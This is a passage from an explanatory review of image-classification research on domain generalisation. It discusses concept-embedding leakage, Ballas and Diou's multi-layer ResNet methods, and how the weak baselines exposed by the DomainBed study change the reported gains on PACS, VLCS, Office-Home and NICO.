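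*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) examined this with concept embedding models, which represent each attribute by several numbers instead of one score and so can leak more information. On shifted images, these numbers moved outside their range on familiar images. In MixCEM, a model designed to prevent this, they appeared to stay within it, and correcting attributes by hand was much more effective. The evidence on the range comes from two-dimensional maps of the features, which can distort distances. It is still consistent with the class predictor using leaked information that may remain wrong after a person corrects an attribute such as "red wings".

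### Using several layers at once

Ballas and Diou built their system around network depth, whereas the systems above rely on attributes as a kind of content. The first version, described in *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Robust OOD Image Classification* (2022), gives the final classifier features from many layers of a ResNet-18. Ballas and Diou argue that earlier layers respond to parts such as legs and a mane, which a horse has whether it stands in sand or snow. On NICO, a dataset of animals and vehicles in different surroundings, this version was 3 to 4 points more accurate than a plain ResNet-18 in surroundings absent from training.

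The later version, in *Multiscale and Multilayer Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Ballas and Diou, 2023), attaches a small extra network to each of 13 layers. Each network reduces the number of features, keeps the strongest responses at several scales, and passes the result to the classifier. During training, spatial dropout randomly switches off whole features so that the classifier cannot depend on a few of them.

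An optional extra loss makes the features of same-class images more similar, and those of different-class images less similar, at every chosen layer. It usually raised accuracy further. Like Zou and colleagues' residual-prediction training, it makes intermediate layers better at distinguishing classes.

The ablations do not isolate the benefit of earlier layers, because Ballas and Diou never varied which layers they used or attached the extra networks to the last layer alone. The changes they did test had large effects. On PACS, a plain ResNet-18 averaged 80.5 per cent over the four test domains. All six multi-layer versions without spatial dropout did worse, so access to earlier layers was evidently not enough by itself to improve on the plain network. Three of the six with spatial dropout beat it, and the best reached 82.8 per cent.

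### The problem of weak baselines

A new method can look good because the researchers tuned it more carefully than the plain network they compared it with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this in 2020 with DomainBed, a common test bed for domain generalisation. They compared plain training with eight specialised methods, using the same networks, image alterations and number of attempts to find good settings for each. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

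Plain training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for the best specialised method and 66.8 per cent for a method that used the MMD to align the training domains. On PACS, plain training reached 85.7 per cent, above the best published result cited in the paper, 84.5 per cent. The paper's explanation is a larger network, stronger image alterations and careful tuning. Earlier gains over plain training may therefore have been real in those papers' set-ups without showing that the new ideas were better than ordinary improvements to training.

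The same check changes the picture for the multi-layer system. All the results below use a ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Plain training, 2023 comparison | Plain training, DomainBed study | Several layers | Several layers and extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.3% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| VLCS | 76.8% | 77.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Office-Home | 67.3% | 67.5% | 69.6% | 71.1% |

On PACS, the full system's lead shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.3, which is within the margin of error. Without the extra loss, the system scores lower than the better-tuned plain network on both PACS and VLCS. Even the full system scored 76.3 per cent on the PACS sketches, where shape attributes should help most, compared with 79.1 for the better-tuned network. The results come from separate studies with different data splits, so small differences mean little.

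The gain on Office-Home is more convincing. This dataset has 65 classes of everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, and the full system is 3.6 points ahead of the stronger baseline. Ballas and Diou also reused their main settings from PACS and VLCS instead of choosing new ones. The system does seem to help there, but the gain could come from the earlier layers, the added networks, the dropout or the extra loss.

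Baselines for the same task can also differ between papers by the same researchers. On NICO, with three surroundings per class left out of training, the plain ResNet-18 scored 79.6 per cent in the 2022 paper and 83.8 per cent in the 2023 paper. The first multi-layer system scored 82.8 per cent, above the earlier baseline but below the later one. The surroundings left out were chosen at random, which may explain part of the difference.

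Results also depend on how researchers choose settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using images from the test domain, plain training's average rose from 67.0 to 68.9 per cent, a larger gain than any specialised method achieved under equal conditions. In the multi-layer system, changing one setting of the extra loss moved the average on PACS between 81.9 and 85.4 per cent, a range of 3.5 points, compared with the 3 points separating the system from its own plain baseline.

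By 2023, according to Ballas and Diou, combining several trained networks was notably improving results on these benchmarks. They left such methods out of their comparison to keep it fair. One such method keeps a large collection of pretrained models and picks the most suitable for the new images. It needs neither named attributes nor features from intermediate layers.
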